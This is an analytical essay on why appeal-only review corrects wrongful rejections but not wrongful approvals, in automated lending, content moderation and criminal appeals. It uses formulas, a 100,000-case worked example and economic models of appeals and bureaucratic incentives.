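# Review on appeal only: why wrongful rejections get corrected and wrongful approvals do not

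## What an appeal-only review does to each kind of error

Under appeal-only review, a case gets a second decision only when someone contests the first. Lenders, benefit offices and social media platforms often work this way now that software makes many of their first decisions. The software approves or rejects each case, and a human reviews the file when a rejected person objects. American criminal courts had a similar arrangement before this software existed. A convicted defendant can appeal, but the prosecution generally cannot appeal an acquittal. Stith (1990) examined some consequences of that asymmetry in *The Risk of Legal Error in Criminal Cases*.

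Suppose a platform's filter removes a mother's photograph of herself breastfeeding because it classes the picture as nudity. She appeals, and a moderator restores it. Suppose also that a bank's scoring model refuses a loan to a man who would have repaid it, because his credit file still lists a debt he settled years ago. He asks for a person to review the application and gets the loan. The filter also leaves up a post that threatens a local councillor in slang it does not recognise, and the model approves a loan to a woman who will stop paying in the fourth month. The person who posted the threat has no reason to complain, the councillor never sees the post, and the borrower is pleased to have the money, so nobody appeals and neither decision is reviewed.

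Law can widen the gap between how easily wrongful rejections and wrongful approvals are corrected. Under Article 18 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), on consumer credit, a lender that rejects an application after automated processing must tell the applicant how to contest the decision. The article also bars a lender from cancelling a loan because it assessed the borrower incorrectly, unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information. Member states must apply the directive from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ CCD II* (2023).

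### Two stages and two errors

All four cases pass through a first stage, the initial decision to approve or reject. Approval means leaving the post up in moderation and granting the loan in credit. A false rejection turns down a case that deserved approval, like the photograph, and a false approval accepts a case that deserved rejection, like the threat. Only the photograph and the refused loan go on to the appeal-only stage.

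Errors are easier to identify in credit than in moderation. A lender sees whether a borrower repays, although it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A post has no such later outcome, so someone has to judge it against a rule. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, defines a removal as wrong if it conflicts with the platform's own policy on the same evidence. By this definition, a platform with a terrible policy could have no false rejections. The arithmetic below works with this standard or a stricter one, provided the same standard applies at both stages.

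Writers use different names for the two errors, and the same name can refer to opposite errors. In *Beyond Hate* (2026), on the moderation of hateful material, a false positive is a harmless post that the classifier marks as hateful. A lender whose model predicts repayment would use the same term for the opposite error, approving a loan that goes bad. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) uses the clearer terms "over-moderation" and "under-moderation", but neither fits a loan.

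### The two formulas

Six quantities describe the whole process. The last column gives invented values for a worked example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| r | share of cases deserving approval that the first stage rejects | 5% |
| f | share of cases deserving rejection that the first stage approves | 20% |
| aw | share of wrongly rejected people who appeal | 30% |
| ar | share of rightly rejected people who appeal | 5% |
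| c | chance that the reviewer reverses a wrong rejection on appeal | 80% |
| e | chance that the reviewer reverses a right rejection on appeal | 10% |

Take a case that deserves approval. It ends in rejection only if the first stage rejects it, which happens with probability r, and the appeal stage then fails to rescue it. A rescue needs an appeal and a reviewer who gets it right, so its probability is aw·c. The final rate of false rejections is therefore

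r(1 − aw·c).

A case that deserves rejection can end in approval by two routes. The first stage may approve it, with probability f, and since nobody contests an approval it stays approved. Or the first stage may reject it, with probability 1 − f, after which the person appeals and the reviewer mistakenly gives way. Adding the routes, the final rate of false approvals is

f + (1 − f)·ar·e.

The second term can't be negative, so the final rate of wrongful approvals never falls below f. It equals f when no rightly rejected person appeals or when the reviewer never wrongly approves an appeal. Better reviewers, clearer forms and faster replies can reduce the rate of wrongful rejections to zero, but they can only keep the rate of wrongful approvals from rising.

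The appeal rates depend on several conditions, which *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) identifies from 65 submissions on a proposed Australian ethics framework for AI. A person must know that the decision exists and can be contested, have enough explanation to judge whether contesting it is worthwhile, and have a usable way to reach a reviewer. Wrongly rejected people can drop out at any of these points, which lowers aw. A third party harmed by a false approval usually fails the first condition, because nobody tells the councillor that a filter considered the threat and let it through.

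Both formulas assume that approved cases never reach the reviewer and that adding an appeal stage does not change r and f. The second assumption might be false if the possibility of reversal changes how the first-stage staff or model decide cases.

### One hundred thousand cases

Suppose that of 100,000 cases, 90,000 deserve approval and 10,000 deserve rejection. The first stage wrongly rejects 5% of the 90,000, or 4,500. It wrongly approves 20% of the 10,000, or 2,000, and correctly rejects the other 8,000.

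Of the 4,500 people wrongly rejected, 1,350 appeal and 1,080 win, which reduces wrongful rejections to 3,420. Of the 8,000 rightly rejected, 400 appeal and 40 win, which raises wrongful approvals from 2,000 to 2,040.

The appeal stage corrects 27 false rejections for each false approval it adds, because there are 0.56 wrongly rejected people for every rightly rejected one, the wrongly rejected are six times as likely to appeal, and their appeals are eight times as likely to succeed. An institution would have to consider one false approval worse than 27 false rejections for the stage to do more harm than good. The 40 false approvals it adds matter less than the 2,000 that no reviewer opened, which would remain even if every wrongly rejected person appealed and won.

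The reviewer overturned 1,120 of the 1,750 contested decisions, a reversal rate of 64%. The system's error rate is much lower, at 36% of all rejections and 6.5% of all decisions. Real reversal rates also cover only contested decisions. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. We can't infer the error rate for uncontested decisions from that figure, and especially not how many harmful posts stayed up without a complaint.

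Agarwal and colleagues use reversals to set a lower bound on the total number of wrongful removals, since each genuine reversal is one wrongful removal. In the example, subtracting the 40 mistaken reversals from the 1,120 gives a lower bound of 1,080, about a quarter of the true figure of 4,500. The bound holds regardless of who appeals, because wrongful removals that nobody appeals can only make the count too low. In their own illustration, a platform removes a million posts, reverses 47,000 of those removals and has declared in advance that no more than 3% of its removals would be wrong. The reversals amount to 4.7% of removals, so the platform has missed its target unless more than 36.2% of the appeals it granted were themselves mistakes. The paper includes no data from any platform, so it is an open question how often this check would catch a platform missing its target.

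The matching bound for false approvals needs a different record, a count of items that the platform left up and then removed after someone reported them. Agarwal and colleagues use this count to compute a ceiling on recall, the share of violating items that the platform removes. If the platform correctly removed T items and later confirmed C misses, recall can be no higher than T/(T + C). An institution that reviews only appeals against rejection confirms no misses, so C is zero and the ceiling is 100%. Its records are consistent with missing nothing, even though the first stage in the example catches 80% of what it should reject.

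### Second reviews that do not wait for an appeal

If a reviewer with the same skill sees every rejection, contested or not, both appeal rates in the formulas become 100%. False rejections fall much further, to 900, and false approvals rise to 2,800. The reviewer opens 12,500 files, compared with 1,750 at the appeal stage, and corrects only 4.5 false rejections for each false approval added, because the files now include all the correctly rejected people, most of whom would not have appealed. False approvals still cannot fall below 2,000.

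A reviewer who sees every case can go below that floor, since approvals now get a second look too. The result depends on how often the reviewer overturns wrongful approvals and how often they overturn rightful ones, neither of which matters when only appeals are reviewed. If the reviewer overturns 80% of wrongful approvals, the same rate as for wrongful rejections, and 1% of rightful approvals, false rejections fall to 1,755 and false approvals to 1,200. The 1% matters a great deal because it applies to 85,500 rightful approvals. At 3%, full review leaves slightly more false rejections than appeals alone, and at 10% it leaves 9,450, more than twice as many as the first stage made. Full review is therefore an improvement only if the reviewer very rarely overturns rightful approvals. The table compares these designs using the 1% figure and adds a reviewer who sees only approvals.

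| Second review | Files opened | False rejections | False approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4,500 | 2,000 |
| Contested rejections | 1,750 | 3,420 | 2,040 |
| Every rejection | 12,500 | 900 | 2,800 |
| Every approval | 87,500 | 5,355 | 400 |
| Every case | 100,000 | 1,755 | 1,200 |

Sah and Stiglitz (1985) worked out the general form of this tradeoff in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, which compares two ways of arranging a pair of fallible screens. In a polyarchy, a project that one firm rejects goes to a second firm, which may accept it. In a hierarchy, a project that a lower bureau accepts goes to a higher one, which may reject it. If each screen independently accepts a given project with probability p, the polyarchy accepts it with probability p(2 − p) and the hierarchy with probability p². The polyarchy's probability is higher by 2p(1 − p) for good and bad projects alike,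 so it makes fewer false rejections and more false approvals, however one defines a good project.

Whether a polyarchy or a hierarchy is better depends on the mix of incoming cases and how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose both screens have the first-stage error rates from the example, so that each passes a good case 95% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. The polyarchy then makes 225 false rejections and 3,600 false approvals, while the hierarchy makes 8,775 and 400. (These figures differ from the table because the second screen here has the same error rates as the first.) The polyarchy is better unless a false approval does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a false rejection. Sah and Stiglitz find more generally that a better mix of incoming projects improves a polyarchy's performance relative to a hierarchy's. An appeal-only stage is a polyarchy in which a rejected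 project reaches the second firm only if its owner asks.

Organisations settle for that because of cost. In a later model, Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, add committees whose members each evaluate every project. A committee that needs only one vote to accept a project follows the same rule as a polyarchy of the same size, but it pays for every member's evaluation, while the polyarchy stops at the first acceptance. If evaluation were free, they argue, an organisation could easily reach error-free selection by adding evaluators. That conclusion assumes that evaluators do not share each other's mistakes, and a human reviewer who works from the same rulebook as the software may well share some. For the same reason, the table probably overstates the accuracy of every row with a second reviewer.

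Segura and Zhang (2024) find a similar split in a bargaining model of platform moderation that compares four procedures. Counter-notice, in which the person who posted an item can answer a complaint against it, leads to the fewest wrongful removals. Voting by users leaves the fewest violations up, and a central decision by the platform costs least. When the platform can design its own procedure, a repeated counter-notice, similar to Wikipedia's discussion pages, eliminates error, but a central decision serves consumers best once costs are counted. A model of this kind cannot show how large these differences would be on a real platform.

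### Four views and three questions

People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about what an institution should do. One view is that it should keep the appeal-only stage, because the people who object point scarce reviewers to the cases most worth reopening and other mechanisms deal with bad approvals. Another is that a one-sided appeal distorts the first stage, since a decision-maker who can be overturned only for rejecting has a reason to approve. A third is that people harmed by an approval should be able to appeal too, as users in the European Union already can when a platform leaves flagged content online, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*. A fourth is that the institution should check a sample of its approvals without waiting for complaints. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons,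 Velloso and Miller, 2021) suggests that auditing may reveal systemic problems that individual challenges miss.

They disagree on three questions, each about a quantity in the formulas. The first is whether appeals uncover most wrongful rejections, or whether aw is so low, and so uneven between groups of people, that the stage mainly helps those who know how to complain. The second is whether wrongful approvals come to light without an appeal, through missed payments or reports from other users, which would reduce the 2,000 in the example. The third is whether the first decision changes when only rejections can be appealed, so that r falls and f rises before anyone reviews a case.

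## The case for reviewing only the rejections people contest

The case for appeal-only review is that an institution can't tell which of its rejections are wrong without opening the files, but many of the people it rejected can. An applicant turned down for a loan over a debt he has settled remembers paying it, may still have the letter that proves it, and wants the loan enough to spend an afternoon on an appeal. A right of appeal lets people like him point out the files worth opening.

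Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, built an economic model of courts on this idea. He wanted to explain why legal systems pay for appeals instead of spending the same money on better trials, and why they let the losing party start an appeal instead of having the higher court pick cases.

### How a cost can sort good appeals from bad ones

In the model, a first court sometimes makes mistakes, and the losing party knows whether it made one in their case. The appeals court is fallible too, but it recognises mistakes more reliably than the first court. The losing party weighs the cost of appealing against the likely benefit.

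Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* (1996) puts the comparison in a few symbols. Let Rc be the expected return from appealing when the first decision was an error, and Rn the expected return when it was not. Rc is larger, because the higher court is more likely to reverse a real error. Let k be the cost of appealing to the person who appeals. If

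Rc > k > Rn,

then people appeal when the decision was wrong and stay away when it was right. If k is below Rn, every disappointed person appeals, but the state can add a fee that lifts the total cost above Rn while keeping it below Rc. If k is above Rc, nobody appeals, and a subsidy can bring the cost down into the same range.

Suppose a loan is worth €1,000 to an applicant, and the reviewer reverses 80% of wrong refusals and 10% of right ones, as in the worked example of 100,000 cases. The expected return from appealing is €800 for someone wrongly refused and €100 for someone rightly refused. If the paperwork and the wait cost €300, only wrongly refused applicants appeal. If appealing takes one click and costs €5, every refused applicant appeals, and adding a €295 fee would again limit appeals to those wrongly refused.

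Under perfect sorting, every wrongly rejected person appeals and nobody else does. In the worked example, the reviewer would then open 4,500 files, all of them wrongful rejections, and leave 900 uncorrected. Reviewing every rejection also leaves 900 uncorrected, but the reviewer has to open 12,500 files, nearly three times as many, and wrongly approves 800 people.

Shavell argues that appeals are also cheaper than a better first stage, which would need extra spending in every case. If a review costs €40, then 4,500 reviews cost €180,000, which would buy only €1.80 of extra checking in each of the 100,000 cases. This argument is stronger for trials, where more care takes more of a judge's time in each case, than for software. A better model costs about the same to build whether it decides a thousand cases or a million, so a large lender might do better to improve its model.

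Review on appeal also depends on people knowing enough to contest a decision. A litigant has sat through the trial, but a refused applicant may have only a short letter. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling people what would have had to be different for the decision to go the other way. In their example, an applicant learns that the lender refused her because her income was £30,000 and that £45,000 would have been enough. If she earns £48,000, she knows the lender has the wrong figure. This helps her less if the figure is right but the lender's model gives it too much weight, since she can't see from the explanation that people like her usually repay.

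### Do the right people appeal?

Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, objected that Shavell's judges behave like automatons. If only people with good cases appeal, a judge who understands this can reverse every appealed decision without reading the file. Once reversal is certain, people with bad cases appeal too, and appeals no longer separate good cases from bad. In the worked example, if a reviewer granted every appeal, all 8,000 rightly rejected people would soon appeal, and all 10,000 cases that deserved rejection would end in approval.

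Shavell had seen the problem and proposed that the rules of procedure should forbid judges to draw the inference. Schwartz answered that such a rule is not credible, because a judge who knows what the appeal implies has no reason to ignore it. Shavell based his reply on how judges actually behave. The civil procedure teachers he asked thought it would be unseemly, and perhaps grounds for reversal, for a judge to cite the fact of the appeal as a reason. Chopard, Marion and Roussey (2014), in *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?*, side with Shavell on the grounds that appeals courts reconsider cases in full. I find this convincing for judges who must publish reasons, but less so for a moderator who decides each appeal in seconds and learns that most of them succeed. A platform could guard against moderators drawing the inference by mixing some uncontested removals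 into the queue without marking them.

Schwartz's other objection is that Shavell lets people choose whether to appeal but takes the cases reaching the first court as given. If a cost can sort people at the appeal stage, it could also sort them before the first decision. Fewer weak cases would then arrive, so the first court would make fewer mistakes and there would be fewer to correct on appeal. Shavell replies that a court that heard only good claims could still err over the amount of damages or the length of a sentence. That reply helps little when the first decision is only yes or no, as when a filter removes a post or leaves it up. The worked example also takes the cases as given, since it fixes the number of bad ones at 10,000. If a lender published its criteria and 2,000 people who deserved refusal stopped applying, false approvals would fall by 400 without any review, which appeals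 from refused applicants could not achieve.

Another doubt is that people may decide whether to appeal for reasons unrelated to whether the decision was wrong. Hylton and Kim (2026), in *The Economics of Appeals*, model how the opportunity cost of a trial judgment affects each side's decision to appeal. In their model, civil plaintiffs are reluctant to appeal, while civil defendants and people convicted of crimes lean towards it, whether or not the court made a mistake. If litigants in the model are pessimistic enough about their chances, appeals courts do little to correct errors or discipline the judges below them.

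In the loan example, a wrongly refused woman who believes that one appeal in five succeeds expects €200 from appealing, less than the €300 it costs her, so she gives up a case she would probably have won. A rightly refused man who thinks he has a one-in-two chance expects €500, so he appeals. Someone who can get the same loan from another bank has little to gain from appealing, even if the refusal was plainly wrong.

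Appeals in American courts seem to separate wrong decisions from right ones imperfectly. Shavell (2010), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, reports that about three-quarters of the hundreds of thousands of appeals brought each year fail. If only victims of error appealed, that failure rate would mean that higher courts let most errors stand. Shavell's explanation is that people appeal too often because they pay neither the other side's costs nor the court's.

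His remedy is to let appellants ask for a cheap preliminary review first. In his example, a full appeal costs society $100,000, a preliminary review costs $20,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000. An appeal with a 15% chance of success isn't worth hearing, because its expected benefit is only $37,500. From the preliminary review, the court learns whether the chance of reversal is really 10% or 90%. With these figures, a preliminary review is worthwhile when the initial chance is between about 23% and 69%, and above that the case should go straight to a full appeal. Online, the equivalent might be a moderator who looks briefly at contested removals and passes the doubtful ones to a specialist.

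### What a reviewer finds in each file

Appeals can be a good use of reviewers' time even if they separate wrongful rejections from correct ones imperfectly. In the worked example, only 30% of wrongly rejected people appeal, but 1,350 of the 1,750 contested rejections are wrong, or 77%. By comparison, 2,000 of the 87,500 approvals are wrong, or 2.3%.

A reviewer who corrects 80% of the errors she opens therefore fixes 0.77 × 0.8 = 0.617 errors per contested file, compared with 0.023 × 0.8 = 0.0183 per approval opened at random. The first figure is about 34 times the second, so a false approval would have to do about 34 times as much harm as a false rejection for reviewing random approvals to be as good a use of her time as reviewing appeals.

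This calculation counts only the errors she fixes. She also makes errors when she approves 10% of the rightly rejected people who appeal and overturns 1% of rightful approvals. Suppose a false rejection does one unit of harm and a false approval does h units. Reviewing a contested file then prevents a net 0.617 − 0.023h units of harm on average, and reviewing a random approval prevents 0.0183h − 0.0098. The two are equal when h is about 15. The table repeats both calculations for other groups of rejections.

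| Files the reviewer opens | Share that are errors | Break-even harm ratio, counting only errors fixed | Break-even harm ratio, counting her own errors too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested rejections | 77% | 34 | 15 |
| Rejections picked at random | 36% | 16 | 3.6 |
| Uncontested rejections | 29% | 13 | 2.7 |

Each ratio is how many times worse a false approval must be than a false rejection before her time is better spent reviewing random approvals. The first row differs from the others in the last column because people who were wrongly rejected are more likely to appeal. When she reviews uncontested rejections, she sees far more people who deserved rejection, and she mistakenly approves some of them.

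A ratio of 15 is high for a platform that treats a wrongly removed post and a wrongly kept one as roughly equal, but it is plausible for a lender. A bank that loses €6,000 on a bad loan and earns €400 on a good one has that ratio if it counts only its own money. Counting the refused applicant's loss as well would lower it.

Efficiency is therefore a strong reason to review contested rejections first, but a weaker reason to review nothing else, because contested files run out. After the 1,750th, the remaining files are uncontested rejections and approvals, and a wrongful approval needs to be only 2.7 times as harmful as a wrongful rejection for approvals to be worth reviewing first. An institution can't calculate this threshold for itself until it has some estimate of how many of its approvals are wrong.

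### A hearing for the person refused

Defenders of appeal-only review can also argue from fairness, regardless of the error counts. On this view, an institution owes a hearing to someone its machine rejects, but not to someone it approves, who has nothing to complain about. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains a version of this duty. It restricts decisions made solely by machine that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where such a decision is allowed because a contract requires it or the person has consented, Article 22(3) entitles the person to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

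The right to contest a decision belongs to the person the decision is about. A borrower who got the loan has little reason to use that right, and a councillor threatened in a post that the filter approved probably can't use it, because the decision was about someone else's post. Being fair to people who are refused doesn't rule out a duty to the councillor as well, so this argument supports allowing appeals against rejections more than it supports having no other form of review.

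A hearing may matter in itself or only because it corrects mistakes. If it matters only for correcting mistakes, the fairness argument adds nothing to the argument about information. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) tested this with 1,919 job seekers in the United States, who each made eight choices between two imaginary hiring systems. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, whether the system explained it, and whether applicants could ask for a human from the start, get a human re-review after a rejection, or rely on an independent bias audit. They also varied in how often they wrongly rejected qualified applicants, at 10%, 20% or 30%.

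Adding an appeal raised the probability that a respondent chose a system by 15.6 percentage points. The option of having a human from the start added 12.9 points, an explanation 12.8 and a bias audit 6.8. Having a human involved in the decision itself added 27.2 points, about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%, which added 28.5.

The two accounts differ on whether an appeal should become more attractive as errors become more common. With the same appeal rate and reviewer, an appeal stage corrects three times as many wrongful rejections when the first stage wrongly rejects 30% as when it wrongly rejects 10%. Someone who valued appeals only for their corrections should therefore value one much more at the higher rate. But the value respondents placed on an appeal hardly changed across the range, and the researchers could rule out a change of more than 3 points in either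 direction.

Wang and colleagues conclude, with caveats, that applicants may value the procedure partly for its own sake. Respondents might have doubted that appeals work in a system that errs so often, or taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system made fewer errors than stated. The choices were hypothetical and the appeals were free, whereas a real appeal takes time and may fail.

The experiment also included only wrongful rejections, and every respondent was in the position of someone the system might reject. It is good evidence that applicants prefer an appeal they can use to an audit that someone else runs, and employers can't assume that one replaces the other. But it left out people harmed by false approvals, such as colleagues who have to work with an unsuitable hire, and they might rank the two differently.

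### When one error is worse than the other

The best-known reason for correcting only one kind of error comes from criminal law, where many people think it much worse to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one. A conviction corresponds to a rejection and an acquittal to an approval. In the United States, the Constitution's Double Jeopardy Clause, which protects people from a second trial for the same offence, bars prosecutors from appealing acquittals. The bar holds even if the judge misdirected the jury or wrongly excluded evidence, according to *Colorado Appellate Courts "Disapproving" Lower Court Decisions That Led to Acquittal* (2025), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Colorado has for a century let prosecutors appeal acquittals on the condition that the appeal can't change the result, so the higher court can correct the law for future cases while the defendant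 stays free.

Some other countries let prosecutors appeal acquittals. Chopard and colleagues note that French prosecutors can do so for serious crimes. Italy abolished most prosecution appeals against acquittals in 2006, but the Italian Constitutional Court (2007) struck down the ban a year later after appeal courts challenged it. In *Judgment No. 320 Year 2007* (2007), on a related ban covering summary trials, the court accepted that prosecution and defence need not have identical rights, so long as any restriction is reasonable. A later amendment again limits prosecutors' appeals against some acquittals, but not for the gravest crimes. LaPresse reports in *Paganelli murder, Rimini Public Prosecutor's Office to appeal against Dassilva's acquittal* (2026) that prosecutors plan to contest an acquittal in a murder trial.

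Economists have found it hard to explain why a wrongful conviction should count for more than a wrongful acquittal. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) point out that the standard theory of deterrence treats the two errors as equal. Suppose courts acquit 20% of guilty defendants and convict 5% of innocent ones. Committing the crime then raises a defendant's chance of conviction from 5% to 80%, a gap of 75 points. Raising either error rate by one point narrows the gap to 74, so both errors weaken deterrence equally.

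Rizzolli and Saraceno (2013), in *Better that ten guilty persons escape*, include the cost of punishment when comparing the two errors. Wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals weaken deterrence equally, but a wrongful conviction also makes the public pay for a prison cell. So long as courts convict the guilty more often than the innocent, a wrongful conviction therefore costs society more, even if neither error is morally worse. They use this to explain why criminal courts demand such strong evidence. To extend the argument to appeals, one must add that a higher court reviewing acquittals would sometimes convict an innocent person whom the first court had rightly freed.

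In the worked example, reviewing all 87,500 approvals corrects 1,600 false approvals and creates 855 false rejections. If one false rejection is as bad as ten false approvals, those corrections do only as much good as preventing 160 false rejections, so the review does far more harm than good. It breaks even when a false approval is a little over half as bad as a false rejection. Anyone who weighs the errors as criminal law traditionally does has a reason to leave approvals alone, even if reviewing them is free.

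Some scholars doubt that the bar on appeals protects the innocent. *Why Pro-Defendant Criminal Procedure Might Hurt the Innocent* (Garoupa and Rizzolli 2007) shows that under certain assumptions it harms innocent defendants, because prosecutors change their behaviour in response. For instance, a prosecutor with only one chance at a conviction might push harder at the trial. Stith and others have raised similar worries about judges. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell 2006) argues that the threat of appeal improves first decisions.

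The argument from prison costs doesn't apply to lending, because refusing a loan costs the bank almost nothing to carry out, while granting a bad one loses it money. In moderation, removing a post and leaving it up both cost the platform very little, so a defender of appeal-only moderation has to argue instead that silencing a lawful speaker is worse than leaving a threat online. Whether it is worse depends on the post and on who is affected.

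## The case that one-sided appeals push decisions toward approval

The calculations so far have held the first stage's error rates fixed. But the people who make first decisions know which of their mistakes can be appealed. A benefits officer who refuses a claim may have to defend the refusal to her manager, whereas a claimant she wrongly approves has no reason to appeal. If this makes her more likely to approve claims, one-sided appeals increase the number of wrongful approvals as well as failing to correct them.

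### An official who answers only for complaints

Prendergast's *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (2003) presents an economic model of this temptation. It covers any official who hands out something people want even when they shouldn't have it, such as a medical procedure, a residence permit or a decision not to arrest them.

In the model, half of all claimants deserve the benefit. The official studies each claim and reaches the right answer with probability q, which is higher if she makes an effort. Claimants know whether they deserve the benefit and can complain, and the manager chooses how often to investigate. A successful investigation reveals the truth, and if the official was wrong, the manager corrects the decision and fines her. Everyone wants the benefit, so nobody complains about receiving it in error. Rightly refused people don't complain either, because an investigation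 would only confirm the refusal.

Let R be the chance that the manager investigates a complaint, A the chance that he checks an approval, and D the fine. Suppose the official thinks a claim is undeserving. If she refuses it, she is wrong with probability 1 − q, the claimant complains, and her expected fine is (1 − q)·R·D. If she approves it against her own judgment, she is wrong with probability q, but she pays only if the manager happens to check, so her expected fine is q·A·D. Refusing is the safer choice only if

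(1 − q)·R ≤ q·A.

The fine cancels out, so making it heavier doesn't help.

Suppose an official is right 70% of the time and is fined €1,000 for each error her manager finds. If the manager investigates every complaint and never checks approvals, refusing someone she thinks should be refused costs her €300 on average and approving them costs her nothing, so she approves everybody. The manager would have to check 43% of approvals to make refusing as safe as approving.

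A manager who thinks only about correcting errors wouldn't check that many. In Prendergast's example, each extra check costs more than the last (checking a share r of cases costs r²/2, where a correct decision is worth 1). If the official were honest anyway, the manager's best plan would be to investigate every complaint and check a share of approvals equal to the share that are wrong, here 30%. Approving against her judgment then costs the official €210, still less than €300. With these costs the condition fails for any official who sometimes makes mistakes. With other costs it can hold, and then the temptation disappears. Complaints point the manager to errors, but wrongful approvals are mixed in with rightful ones.

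The temptation to approve is strongest in doubtful cases. In the worked example of 100,000 cases, 30% of wrongly rejected people appeal and 80% of them win, so 24% of wrongful rejections are reversed. Suppose the institution also checks 1% of approvals, and a first-stage officer cares only about avoiding reversals. If she thinks a case has probability p of deserving approval, the risk of reversal is 0.24p if she rejects it and 0.01(1 − p) if she approves it, leaving aside the reviewer's own mistakes. Approving therefore carries the lower risk whenever p is above 4%. An officer who thought the two errors equally bad would approve only when p is above 50%.

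Suppose a mild tilt toward approval leads the first stage to reject 3% of good cases instead of 5%, and to approve 30% of bad ones instead of 20%. After appeals, false rejections fall from 3,420 to 2,052 and false approvals rise from 2,040 to 3,035. Total errors fall, and with these figures the tilt does harm only if a false approval is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a false rejection.

### Why a manager might ignore valid complaints

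The manager can make the condition for honest refusals easier to meet by investigating fewer complaints, which makes refusing less risky for the official, or by checking more approvals, which makes approving riskier. Prendergast shows that the best policy does both if the manager wants the official to make an effort and refuse honestly. The table applies his cost assumption to 1,000 claims and an official who is right 70% of the time, so she wrongly refuses 150 people and wrongly approves 150.

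| | If the official were honest anyway | To keep her honest |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints investigated, of 150 | 150 | 133 |
| Approvals checked, of 500 | 150 | 190 |
| Wrongful refusals corrected | 150 | 133 |
| Wrongful approvals corrected | 45 | 57 |
| All investigations | 300 | 323 |
| All errors corrected | 195 | 190 |
| Claimants who end up with the benefit | 605 | 576 |

The manager ignores 17 complaints that he knows are valid, and he opens more files but corrects fewer mistakes. He accepts this because he can't use the rates in the first column. If he did, the official would approve all 1,000 claims, and the checks would leave 350 errors uncorrected instead of 110.

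Prendergast describes the result as oversight biased against claimants, because fewer of them get the benefit than in the first column. Even so, more claimants in this example receive the benefit than deserve it (576 compared with 500).

The manager investigates a smaller share of valid complaints against less accurate officials, because they have more to fear from an honest refusal. The share is 99% for an official who is right 90% of the time and 79% for one who is right 60% of the time. If even a diligent official would be right less than about 53% of the time, the manager does better to give up on getting the official to make an effort and investigate every complaint.

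Giving the official more time also reduces the share of approvals her supervisor must check. If the extra time raises her accuracy from 70% to 80%, the share he must check to balance a fully investigated complaint drops from 43% to 25%. He therefore makes her take longer than the quality of the decision alone would justify. In a later paper, *Bureaucratic Responses* (2016), Prendergast goes further, claiming that where services have no price, bureaucracies ignore the most credible complaints and impose the most red tape on clients who already know what they need.

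If an office takes months, dismisses valid complaints and often refuses applicants, its managers may therefore have countered a temptation to approve. This makes the theory hard to test, since a high refusal rate doesn't rule out the temptation. Managers also have fewer options where the law entitles people to a review. A manager who has to look at every complaint can't use the cheaper mixture in the table, so he must check 43% of approvals instead of 38%. Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective*, a summary for general readers, includes Prendergast's advice that officials need to know that an unhappy client "will not rebound on them". Managers would find that hard to promise to staff whose work a court or regulator can reopen.

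Prendergast points out two limits to the model. First, the temptation to approve depends on wrongful approvals being hard to find. If a car dealer gives a Mercedes to a customer who paid for a Toyota, the owner can find the mistake by comparing the stock with the receipts. A bad loan also becomes obvious when the borrower stops paying, so the model gives less reason to expect a tilt toward approval in lending than in moderation, where a post that breaks the rules looks like any other until someone reads it. Second, the model assumes that only the claimant can complain. Prendergast thinks it fits best where the people who lose from a wrongful approval don't know about it or aren't organised, as when society pays an undeserved unemployment benefit.

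### Taking away one side's appeal

Shavell (2006) reaches a related result by assuming that the adjudicator has her own preferred decision, rather than a wish to keep out of trouble. Her preference differs from the correct decision, perhaps because of her views or a bribe. Two parties with opposite interests know the correct decision, and either can appeal at a cost. If one does, the higher court imposes the correct decision.

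Suppose a tribunal must decide how much one party owes another, the correct sum is €10,000, and an appeal costs €1,000. The recipient appeals any award below €9,000, and the payer appeals any award above €11,000. An adjudicator who would like to award €4,000 knows this and awards €9,000, and one who would like to award €15,000 awards €11,000. Nobody appeals, but the threat of appeal has changed both awards. A low number of appeals therefore doesn't show that a right of appeal has no effect.

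If the payer cannot appeal, the stingy adjudicator still awards €9,000, but the generous one now awards her the full €15,000. The table is based on the assumption that half of adjudicators are stingy and half are generous. Shavell's examples of one-sided appeals are criminal trials, disputes over social security benefits and promotions within a firm, where in effect only one person can object.

| Who can appeal | Stingy adjudicator | Generous adjudicator | Average award | Average error |
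|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €4,000 | €15,000 | €9,500 | €5,500 |
| Both parties | €9,000 | €11,000 | €10,000 | €1,000 |
| Recipient only | €9,000 | €15,000 | €12,000 | €3,000 |
| Recipient only, at no cost | €10,000 | €15,000 | €12,500 | €2,500 |

When only recipients can appeal, the average award rises above the correct amount, but decisions are more accurate than they would be without appeals. Making those appeals free improves accuracy further and raises the average again. An institution that measures only the average would therefore think it had made its decisions worse.

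Appeals don't make any adjudicator in Shavell's model too generous. They move a stingy one towards the correct sum but never beyond it, whereas Prendergast's official approves claims she believes she should refuse. This is because Shavell's adjudicator knows the right answer, and so knows that a correct decision is safe on appeal, while Prendergast's official can refuse in good faith and still be wrong. The argument that appeals distort individual decisions is therefore strongest when the first decision-maker is unsure, as when a moderator reads slang he doesn't recognise.

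### Judges who see only one kind of mistake

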